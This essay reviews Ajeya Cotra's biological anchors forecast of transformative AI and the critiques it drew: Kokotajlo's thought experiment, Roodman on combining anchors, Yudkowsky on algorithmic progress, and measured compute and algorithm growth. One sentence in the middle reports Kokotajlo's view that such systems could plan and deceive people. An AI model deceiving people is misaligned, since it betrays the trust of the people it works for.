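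- OmegaStar: they enlarge AlphaStar ten million times, to about the size of a human brain, and train it on the 30,000 games in the Steam library.
- Amp(GPT-7): they train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, organise copies of it into bureaucracies that split up tasks, and breed from the bureaucracies that do best.
- Crystal Nights: they rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP, so they would have to be a million times more efficient, perhaps by starting with large-brained animals and breeding them for intelligence.
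- Skunkworks: they let software generate thousands of variations on an engineering design, test them in detailed simulations and keep the best.
- Neuromorph: they simulate a brain neuron by neuron from an imperfect scan, at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and search through ten billion versions, running each for a simulated year.

Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that this world would have TAI by the end of 2020, which is the probability that the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP or less. Cotra's median is roughly 10³⁵, so her answer was 50%. His was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's judgement and for things he had overlooked. For Cotra's higher requirements to be right, all five projects would have to fail, along with any he hadn't thought of. He later acknowledged that some of them could fail for the same reason. For example, if bigger models stopped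 getting better, Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably both fall short.

Kokotajlo also calculated how a milder disagreement would change the forecast. Raising the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough from Cotra's 50% to 80%, and spreading the extra 30 points over the lower requirements in proportion to her original probabilities, multiplies each of those probabilities by 1.6. Cotra's model reached 30% shortly after 2040, and 30% times 1.6 is 48%, so the median comes about ten years earlier. Her 18% chance of TAI by 2036 rises to about 29%, or to 32% with Kokotajlo's own 90%. He considered the method conservative because it leaves an implausibly sharp drop in the distribution at 10³⁵.

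Changing the requirement this way gives a median of around 2040. Kokotajlo reached an earlier date by also changing the other inputs. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post, he recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, setting each parameter to the value he believed, and getting "something like median 2030". He was recalling this several years later, but it fits what he wrote under the 2021 post. He thought that a requirement eight orders of magnitude above the largest runs of 2020 would probably be affordable by 2030, which would require training compute to grow about 6.3-fold a year.

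A critic in the 2025 discussion asked why people didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The spreadsheet let him find out which of his disagreements with Cotra were worth arguing about, though it can't show who is right about the inputs.

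### What the fairy leaves out

Almost everyone who answered Kokotajlo's poll agreed with him, which surprised him, but Rohin Shah did not. Shah asked why, if Neuromorph had a good chance of working, nobody had done it for *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, simulating 10,000 worm brains for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually, and that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five anyway. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost $300.

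Shah expected the simulation to produce gibberish, because the plan left so many details open that searching through them all would quickly use up the budget. He doubted the other projects mostly for Cotra's reasons, and he thought that matching a brain with 2020 technology could take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, could imagine people building these systems but didn't see how they would transform anything. Kokotajlo thought they would be able to plan, deceive people and speed up AI research. He admitted that he had explained how developers would train them but had left readers to work out the consequences. This is a serious gap, because it isn't obvious that a program able to win every game on Steam would make the world economy grow ten times faster.

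The thought experiment also gives little evidence about requirements far below 10³⁵ FLOP. Several of the projects use most of the budget, so somebody who finds them convincing could put all the extra probability just under that figure. At the simple growth rate, 10³⁵ FLOP becomes affordable around 2042, which was not near-term in 2020. A funder would want to know about requirements closer to 10²⁹ FLOP. Kokotajlo suggested debating that figure with people who already accepted 10³⁵, because he thought that, on existing trends, a language model would pass human level at predicting text at about 10²⁹ FLOP.

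Joe Carlsmith, whose work supplied the brain estimate, gave 65% for 10³⁵ and 25% for 10²⁹. Kokotajlo put numbers like these into a later model of AI progress, in which AI can speed up AI research, and got a 50% chance of an AI takeoff by 2033. Carlsmith was much closer to Cotra than to Kokotajlo on the requirement, so that date is early mostly because of the assumptions about growth.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also adapted the model and got earlier dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he said he had collected his disagreements before he knew whether they would make the forecast earlier or later. By December 2023 his median forecast was 2030 or earlier.

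### Anchors that cannot all be true

In *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021), David Roodman, an economist who worked at Open Philanthropy, objected to the way the anchors fit together. He wrote the review in April 2020.

The anchors contradict one another, because if a brain-sized model can become transformative with feedback every few seconds, it doesn't need to wait years for feedback. Cotra dealt with this by taking a weighted average of the anchors' distributions. Roodman argued that the anchors all estimate the same quantity, and that the standard way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions, which favours values that all of them allow.

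The two methods can give very different answers. If the short- and long-horizon estimates, with medians of 10³¹ and 10³⁸, are equally wide bell curves on a logarithmic scale, averaging them gives two humps, each with half the probability. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower hump at about 3 × 10³⁴, a value unlikely under either anchor. Roodman himself found this result weird. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors rather than apply the rule mechanically.

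His own attempt has two levels of training. A single network learns in the inner level, much as an animal does while growing up. Researchers try out designs in the outer level, much as evolution does, and each complete inner run counts as one step.

When the review became public in 2022, several readers defended Cotra. They argued that the anchors are competing hypotheses about what the first affordable TAI will look like, so multiplying them together makes no sense. This seems right, given what Cotra meant by the weights, though it leaves the forecast heavily dependent on them. Roodman's rule would also have made matters worse for near-term worlds, because multiplying removes most of the probability that training is cheap.

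### Cotra changes her mind

In August 2022, Cotra moved much closer to Kokotajlo's view. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She put her 2020 figure for 2036 at 15%, slightly below the model's 18%, so her odds for that year had tripled. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the change, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would assume they were safe until 2040.

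These were the main changes to the inputs:

| Input | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Nearly all remote work, especially science | Most AI research and engineering |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Important, and a reason for long horizons | Probably unnecessary at first |
| Shortest horizon considered | 1 to 1,000 seconds, centred on 32 | Also about 1 second, as for a language model |
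| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Nearly ten times more |
| Spending and research progress | Simple trends | Could speed up as AI becomes profitable and helps with research |
| Examples needed for N parameters | Proportional to N^0.8 | Proportional to N |

The first change had the largest effect. Cotra had imagined AI automating science, which would then speed up everything else. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate science. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI made their field ten times faster, they would need only one year. AI research also suits short-horizon training, since there is plenty of code to learn from and experiments can give quick feedback.

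Cotra conceded much of Kokotajlo's case for low requirements and thanked him for discussions of what short-horizon training could look like. But she had seen little evidence that models could learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do; she had decided instead that the first transformative models could manage without that ability. She also still rejected the idea, which she associated with short timelines, that researchers would stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that made abilities jump suddenly. She gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion.

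One commenter doubted that replacing human researchers would speed up AI research so much. Recent records on difficult benchmarks had come from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of computation, and replacing the researchers would not make the computers any faster. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on how much of AI research is waiting for experiments to run.

The objection in the last row of the table would raise the estimate rather than lower it. A DeepMind paper on the Chinchilla model had found that bigger models need more data than Cotra had assumed. Using the paper's exponent for how data grows with model size, instead of Cotra's, multiplies the number of examples needed by a bit more than four when scaling from GPT-3 to her brain-sized model. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* also worried that there wouldn't be enough data, because the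 report's median model already needed 22 trillion data points and one estimate put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion words and word fragments.

Another reader couldn't see how Chinchilla, which found a more efficient way to train models, could make transformative AI arrive later. The reply was that Chinchilla implies a later date only if the model has to be as big as a brain, because a model of that size would need more data than previously thought. If the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, a smaller one trained on more data can do so at lower cost.

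Cotra suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly, to avoid making her earlier views look unreasonable. She also noticed pressure in the other direction, because most of the people around her expected TAI soon. She wrote that the new dates should, in theory, shift money from other causes to AI risk. In practice, the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the capacity to find and assess grants.

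No comparable figures exist for her more recent views, but in February 2026 Astral Codex Ten guessed that her timelines were "probably even shorter now".

### Tasks that take a day

By 2026 there were measurements to set against all this guesswork about horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares their success on tasks with how long the tasks take people. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance that a model succeeds is

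p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

In the same February post, Astral Codex Ten reported that AIs could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a day. It concluded that this ruled out the anchor based on seconds, and argued that the anchor based on years was unlikely because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. It cited a guess by the AI Futures team, the group behind *Beyond The Last Horizon*, that AIs would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development.

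METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model works during training before it gets feedback. Cotra's median values, scaled down to a model with a trillion parameters, imply about 10¹¹ training examples and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each second of horizon. If every example lasted an eight-hour working day, training would take 10²⁹ FLOP. According to figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, physical training computation has grown about 3.6 times a year, which would put the largest runs of early 2026 at around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A trillion-parameter model that can do several hours of work therefore can't have learned mostly from examples that long.

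This suggests that the short-horizon anchor has held up better than Scott Alexander thought in Astral Codex Ten, at least for software. Models seem to learn much of what they need for hours-long tasks from short examples that take little compute and give feedback within seconds, so they need far fewer long examples. The case for the long-horizon anchor now depends on abilities that don't develop this way.

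Software may be a favourable case because a program can be tested in seconds even if it took a month to write, much as Cotra described in 2020. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) found that AIs could often complete very large programming jobs that were easy to verify. Nobody can test a business strategy or a new research direction that quickly, so success with software doesn't show how much training those would need.

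Extrapolating the measurements is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that task lengths would double every 170 days and calculated that AIs would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, after which AI research might speed up substantially. Reaching that length from about 25 minutes takes 8.6 doublings, or growth of almost 400 times. The author wasn't very confident about extending the trend so far, since growth in computing power might slow down and progress in task length might accelerate.

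Even an accurate extrapolation wouldn't show when AI will meet Cotra's lower bar of automating most AI research. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work that is automated. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. To work out how much faster research is going, METR would need detailed logs or recordings showing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the results and writing code themselves.

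## Objections to the assumed growth of computing power and algorithms

A critic could accept all of Cotra's anchors and still think her dates were wrong, because the dates also depend on how fast effective compute grows. That growth depends on trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra spent the least time on her algorithms estimate, and it turned out to be the worst of the three.

### Forty-four times less computation

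Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much the computation needed for image recognition had fallen. They rebuilt six leading models from 2012 to 2019, starting with AlexNet, the network whose results on the ImageNet picture-sorting benchmark helped start the deep learning boom. They trained each model until it was as accurate as AlexNet had been in 2012 and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) this took. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 1/44 as many as AlexNet. Across all six models, the FLOP required halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

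Algorithms in other fields had improved at a similar pace. According to a passage of Cotra's report reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra also knew of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), but chose not to examine it in detail because most of it predated deep learning. She relied instead on Christiano's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

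Cotra then assumed that the computation needed to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than it had for ImageNet. ImageNet gives researchers a single score that large groups can work on improving directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure progress in reducing the computation it required, and any reductions would have to come from techniques developed for other purposes. Halving the requirement might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which is an efficiency gain of about 20–40% a year.

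Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", that there was massive room for judgement in the adjustment, and that some readers would reasonably adjust in the other direction. Kokotajlo was one of the first to do so. In a comment under the *Draft report on AI timelines*, he worried that the computing requirement would fall faster than she projected.

### Running the assumption backwards

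In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tested the halving time against the past. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, somebody should be able to match a recent system using old methods and a modest amount of extra computing power. He picked two examples:

- **GPT-2**, a language model from 2019. Methods from before the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most later language models, should match it with about twice the computation.
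- **AlphaGo**, the Go program. The methods of 2006 should reach professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used.

Yudkowsky thought both were absurd. In 2006 researchers were only just finding ways to train networks several layers deep, and Cotra's halving time implied that everything they had learned since then had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 50. In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits the past very well. Yudkowsky leaves its explanation blank because he couldn't predict what it would be.

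One possible defence is that Cotra's halving time covered only steady, incremental progress. She treated breakthroughs, which make an impossible training run feasible, separately. Deep learning and the Transformer could both count as breakthroughs. But a forecast that runs to 2050 then needs to allow for further breakthroughs.

Hernandez and Brown also measured something different from what Yudkowsky asked about. They measured how much compute new methods needed to match 2012 performance, while Yudkowsky asked how much compute old methods would need to match the new performance. His approach can give a far larger number, as Christiano had found with chess programs. It is also closer to what Cotra needed, because she estimated the compute required to reach a level that no 2020 system had reached, using 2020 methods, and wanted to know how much later methods would reduce it.

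Hans Gundlach and colleagues have since tested something close to the GPT-2 example in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network common in language models before 2017, and compared how quickly each improved with more computation. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the LSTM needed about six times as much computation to match the Transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers extrapolated that it would need about 91 times as much at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

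GPT-2 was larger still, at roughly 10²¹ FLOP, and extending the same line to that scale gives a factor of about 600. That is four orders of magnitude beyond the 10¹⁷ measurement, so the exact figure means little, but even 91 is far more than two. Yudkowsky was right about GPT-2, though the experiments provide no evidence about Go.

The same experiments also support the view that computing power mattered most. Gundlach and his colleagues could account for a total gain of 6,930 times, most of which came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Most of the other innovations they tested gave small improvements that stayed the same at every scale. MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper puts the combined gain from these at less than a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar pattern for the core learning algorithm, with one enormous gain from the Transformer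 and perhaps another factor of ten since 2018.

A good part of the apparent progress in algorithms may be the result of larger training runs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. For small models, algorithms have improved much more slowly than previously thought. This may also explain why Hernandez and Brown found such a modest rate of improvement. They held performance at AlexNet's level, so each new model needed a smaller training run than the last, and this kind of advantage hardly shows in small runs.

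Cotra's model multiplies physical computation by a separate factor for algorithms, which is awkward if progress in algorithms depends on growth in computation. In that case, algorithms will seem to improve quickly while spending is growing quickly, and their progress may slow when that growth stops. Correcting for this would have moved her forecast to an earlier date during a spending boom, but it gives much less reason to expect fast progress afterwards.

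### Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the whole report rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law strictly concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, but people often use the term for the long fall in the price of computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper forever, somebody will eventually be able to afford enough even to rerun evolution, and the choice of anchor affects only the forecast date.

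Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that he had never entirely understood this objection. He granted that the forecast assumes Moore's law lasts long enough, but said it also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argued that, given such assumptions, the model is still useful for calculating a date. He added that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't have mattered much.

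The meteor comparison is a bit too easy, because the forecast needs a yearly growth rate for computing but not for meteors. On the report's assumptions, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a run of 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million. Between 2020 and 2050 the price halves twelve times, which adds 3.6 orders of magnitude. Algorithms improve by 30% a year, which adds about 3.4. Spending rises to $1 billion by 2025, doubles every two years until around 2040 and then grows with the economy, which adds 5.4. The total is a little over twelve orders of magnitude, which is why the median falls around 2050.

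Without falling hardware prices, the largest training run of 2050 would still use nearly 10³² FLOP, more than the median for the short-horizon anchor. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the median forecast depends on cheaper hardware, but wrong to treat cheaper hardware as the whole model. It matters even less for early dates, because spending accounts for 4.7 of the about 8.4 orders of magnitude that the three trends add by 2036.

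Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. This point has held up better than his first. Cotra admitted to spending little time on that part, which he didn't mind, but he thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander agreed that this was where her overall forecast went wrong, and called nostalgebraist "spiritually correct" even though nostalgebraist had been mistaken about Moore's law.

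### A billion dollars by 2025

Cotra's forecast of spending looked extravagant in 2020. The largest published training runs had cost a few million dollars at most, and she expected one to cost $1 billion by 2025. She projected growth from that point by estimating what a company would pay for a whole project to build a transformative model, and how much of that would go to the final training run.

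*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar, compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 superforecasters answered the relevant questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Many of them had estimated what the largest run cost at the time and multiplied that by a modest factor.

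By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. By that measure, Cotra's best guess was about 2.5 times too high, and her conservative guess of $300 million was close. The superforecasters were more than ten times too low, even though they made their forecasts two years later than Cotra and for an earlier date. In 2022, Cotra lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025.

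Hadshar also put the superforecasters' other answers into Cotra's spreadsheet. Those answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, rather than every 2.5 as in Cotra's model, and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years rather than every 2.5. This moved the median from 2050 to about 2090 and lowered the chance of an affordable transformative run by 2030 from 8% to 3%. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070. Their definition of TAI was a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, which is an easier test than Cotra's.

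A funder that distrusted Cotra in 2022 and turned instead to superforecasters, who had the best general records, would have prepared less for an early arrival of transformative AI. Algorithmic progress was the one area where the superforecasters expected faster change than Cotra did. They expected the computation needed for ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years, compared with her estimate of two to three and a half years. Hadshar warned that the two figures were hard to compare, because Cotra expected progress on a narrow task to be easier. In December 2022 Epoch AI published a halving time of about nine months, and by then Cotra's estimate looked too slow.

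### Expected and measured growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor to the biological anchors model. It uses the same idea of effective compute, but also simulates AI speeding up AI research. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and in 2026 Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's original model on Astral Codex Ten. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

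The second number is the product of two annual growth rates. Physical computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms made each FLOP about three times as effective each year. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, though they left out the tendency for training runs to get longer. They expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but the measured figure was 200%.

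Alexander seems to have used 3.6 for both the growth the forecasters expected and the measured growth of physical computation. The first use is probably a mistake. With algorithms improving by 30% a year, Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to about 2.4. Crox's own comparison put Davidson's model at about 2.5 and the measured rate at about 12. The forecasters therefore underestimated growth by more than Alexander's figures suggest.

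The waiting-time formula gives the effect of this on the date. The gap is still twelve orders of magnitude, from the largest training runs of 2020 to a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP.

| Growth assumed | Times per year | Years to close the gap | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run assumptions | 2.4 | 31 | 2051 |
| Astral Codex Ten's figure for the forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Measured physical computation, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
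| Cotra's physical computation, measured algorithms | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured growth in both | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The anchors are the same in every row. Someone who accepted Cotra's compute requirement but knew the true growth rate would have expected a transformative run to be affordable in the early 2030s, when the near-term scenarios considered in 2020 were still possible. Faster growth also makes the dispute over the requirement less important, because at 10.7 times a year, an extra order of magnitude delays the date by slightly less than a year.

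Nearly all of the shortfall so far is in algorithms, although the table makes the error in physical computation look almost as large. Cotra expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 at her own prices, about twice what measured growth implies for the largest runs of early 2026. Over the same six years, algorithms improving by 30% a year would have gained a factor of five, but at the measured rate they gained a factor of more than 700.

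Cotra's decision to slow down the ImageNet trend explains less than a third of that error, counted in orders of magnitude. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted 68% a year, her estimate would still have been far below 200%. Most of the error came from relying on image classifiers. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

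### How far to trust the corrected date

When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for automating the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander reports that these rates give AGI in 2030, but to reach that date Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that the AI systems of 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. Crox thought this second change was more debatable. The growth rates accounted for a bit more than half of the total shift from 2040 to 2030.

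The 11.7-year figure also assumes a larger total saving from better algorithms than Cotra allows. Her cap is two to five orders of magnitude, but algorithms that improve threefold every year would save 5.6 orders of magnitude in that time. Applying a cap of five lengthens the wait only to 12.6 years, while a cap of two lengthens it to 18 years.

Hadshar quotes Cotra's reason for assuming different amounts of algorithmic progress for different anchors. Cotra thought that if a transformative model needed very little computation in 2020, as the lifetime anchor implies, better algorithms would have less room to reduce it. That is plausible, but it meant Cotra assumed the least algorithmic progress in the cases where TAI could come soonest.

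Money is the other limit. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which the data centres for a single generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Gundlach and his colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage depends on scale. If so, measured progress in algorithms might slow at the same time. They also found that the measured rate depends heavily on which older model is the baseline, so the figure of three times a year is much less reliable than a chip price.

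These doubts could push the forecast several years past the early 2030s, but it is hard to justify returning to 2050. Marius Hobbhahn, who guessed correctly in a 2022 review that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and for the fall in prices, but a whole distribution for the computing requirement. A distribution for the growth rate would have put more probability on both early and late dates. Cotra said in 2020 that she was unsure about algorithms, and a model that included her doubts would have given a higher chance of TAI by 2036, even if nobody had predicted the boom.

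### The score in December 2026

Growth may have sped up again since those measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which was caused by reasoning models. These models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so it had no input for this extra computation.

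Enough data now exists to score most of the supply side of the forecast. Cotra was close on spending and on the size of the largest training runs, and did much better than the superforecasters, but she was badly wrong about algorithms.

Nobody can yet check Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one and counted the FLOP. Her forecast date for transformative AI (TAI) is also unresolved, because economic growth has not accelerated on anything like the scale that defines TAI. Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late by comparing it with what forecasters expect now. They have seen six more years of evidence, but they could also be wrong.

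The arrival of TAI by 2030 would be stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast than its absence would be for Cotra's. Her model gave an 8% chance that a transformative training run would be affordable by 2030, while his inputs gave a median of about 2030. He therefore gave TAI by that date about six times the probability that she did, while she gave its absence less than twice the probability that he did. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, that alone won't show that her dates were right.

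## The forecasters' reply that the report sets an upper bound

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the report but kept relying on it. He explained why on Cold Takes on 18 November 2021, a month before he answered Yudkowsky. He used the report to find a year by which he would be surprised if TAI hadn't arrived, whereas critics mostly assumed it was meant to find the most likely year for TAI.

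### Bounding and pinpointing

Kokotajlo had praised the report by comparing it to a climate model, but Karnofsky disagreed with the comparison. He described climate models as making a best guess about each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combining the guesses into a prediction. Cotra's model leaves out obvious factors that will almost certainly matter. For example, a shortage of training data could delay TAI for a long time, and a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner.

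He didn't even expect developers to build TAI the way the report describes, by training one enormous model through blind trial and error. He guessed that narrow AI systems would prove useful and attract money, then spread through the economy and produce data for training broader ones. Eventually some combination of them would automate enough of science to be transformative, without any single "master run".

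The enormous run still limits the date. Suppose that brute-force training would work and becomes affordable in 2055. If somebody finds a cheaper method in 2040, TAI arrives around 2040. If nobody does, a developer can still pay for the expensive method in 2055. An upper limit on the date is the same thing as a lower limit on the probability:

P(TAI by year Y) ≥ P(the brute-force route works and somebody can afford it by year Y)

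The limit is soft because a training run takes time to finish after a developer can afford it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn guessed that building the model and feeling its economic effects could take up to four more years.

Karnofsky gave his own probabilities for three dates, along with the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathise with:

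| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute". They could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take massive amounts of computation to attempt even once, and would have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation in the history of animal brains. When a commenter on his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objected that this last amount of computation was too vast to matter for timing, Karnofsky answered that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of TAI this century.

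### What Cotra had written

Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy is sure that developers will build AGI with the deep learning methods of 2020. Karnofsky replied with passages from the report that take a different view. Cotra called the single enormous model the "big model path" and treated it as one of many. By the time somebody could afford it, she wrote, somebody would plausibly have developed TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". She applied the same reasoning to methods too different to be called descendants of modern machine learning. If she was right about the big model path, her probabilities ought to be too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the visual guide to the report, also describes the brute-force date as a soft upper bound, and Cotra gave its author detailed feedback.

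So Karnofsky didn't invent the upper bound to escape Yudkowsky's criticism, but Cotra didn't leave her result as a bound. She thought many of the distortions in her estimates pushed the probabilities up. Each anchor also already stood for a broad range of unknown methods of similar difficulty, so her numbers included some of the alternative routes. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. She settled on calling the probabilities a rough central estimate, and admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

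Somebody who reads 2050 as an upper bound should expect TAI before then, while somebody who reads it as a central estimate should think a later date just as likely. In her 2022 update, Cotra recalled that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020. She was therefore treating them as a central estimate, even if the model's logic supported only an upper bound. The reasons for an earlier date and the reasons for a later one may have cancelled out, but she had only her own judgement as evidence for that.

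### If the expensive route doesn't work

The bound assumes that some amount of computation within the vast range covered by the anchors would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years if they suddenly had it. Cotra spelled out this assumption in her interview with Filan and said that anyone who gives it a 10% probability will get at most a 10% chance of TAI this century from the model.

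Cotra started with a 90% chance that one of the anchors would be enough, and raised it to 97% by 2100 to allow for discoveries along the way. Leaving it at 90% throughout lowers the chance of TAI by 2100 from roughly 80% to 70%. She thought breakthroughs could bring TAI forward but weren't necessary for it.

Yudkowsky thought the assumption was probably false. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he predicted that the GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He had seen earlier methods stop improving too. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the answers of 107 separate models. Training one much larger network would have been pointless, because wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work. Calculating in 2007 when a company could afford a brain-sized training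 run would have told somebody nothing about when AI would arrive, since the methods of 2007 couldn't have made use of that much computation.

The bound weakens quickly for anyone who doubts the brute-force route. Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of TAI before 2050 and 18% by 2036. For somebody who thinks that route has a 30% chance of working rather than 90%, these fall to about 16% and 6%. Those lower figures are minimums, and the true probabilities could be far higher if other methods arrive, but the model doesn't estimate how likely that is.

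Yudkowsky therefore had to separate his two complaints near the end of the dialogue. The report's date is predictably too late only if the expensive route works, so anyone who doubts that it works needs another reason to expect an earlier date.

Yudkowsky had called the assumption about the design tentative and probably false. Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version was "tentative and probably true". He expected a design not too far from GPT's, though not the exact one, to be a strong contender for producing TAI, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. He also complained, with some reason, that Yudkowsky had spent most of a very long dialogue on other matters.

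A commenter on Karnofsky's reply raised another way the route could fail. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of existing text, and the commenter doubted that anything comparable existed for harder tasks. Somebody replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion paying 2,000 professionals for five years to build training environments. The commenter answered that translations and labelled videos are easy to buy, but that nobody knew what data would teach a transformative task, and money would not help until somebody worked that out.

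### Cheaper methods since 2021

Yudkowsky's case for an earlier date was mostly economic. He argued that researchers look for the cheapest and fastest way to reach the next milestone, so they were very unlikely to wait thirty years until they could afford the most expensive one. AI had already moved from hand-written search programs to statistical methods that had no long training phase, and then to training huge networks. He was certain that more such changes would come, but much less sure when.

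Karnofsky thought this overstated the odds for the next two decades. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous ten years, and neural networks had been among the leading approaches for most of the field's history. Methods may have changed more often before 2012 because none of them worked very well. He wouldn't bet on a new paradigm being dominant by 2040, even if somebody had built AGI by then.

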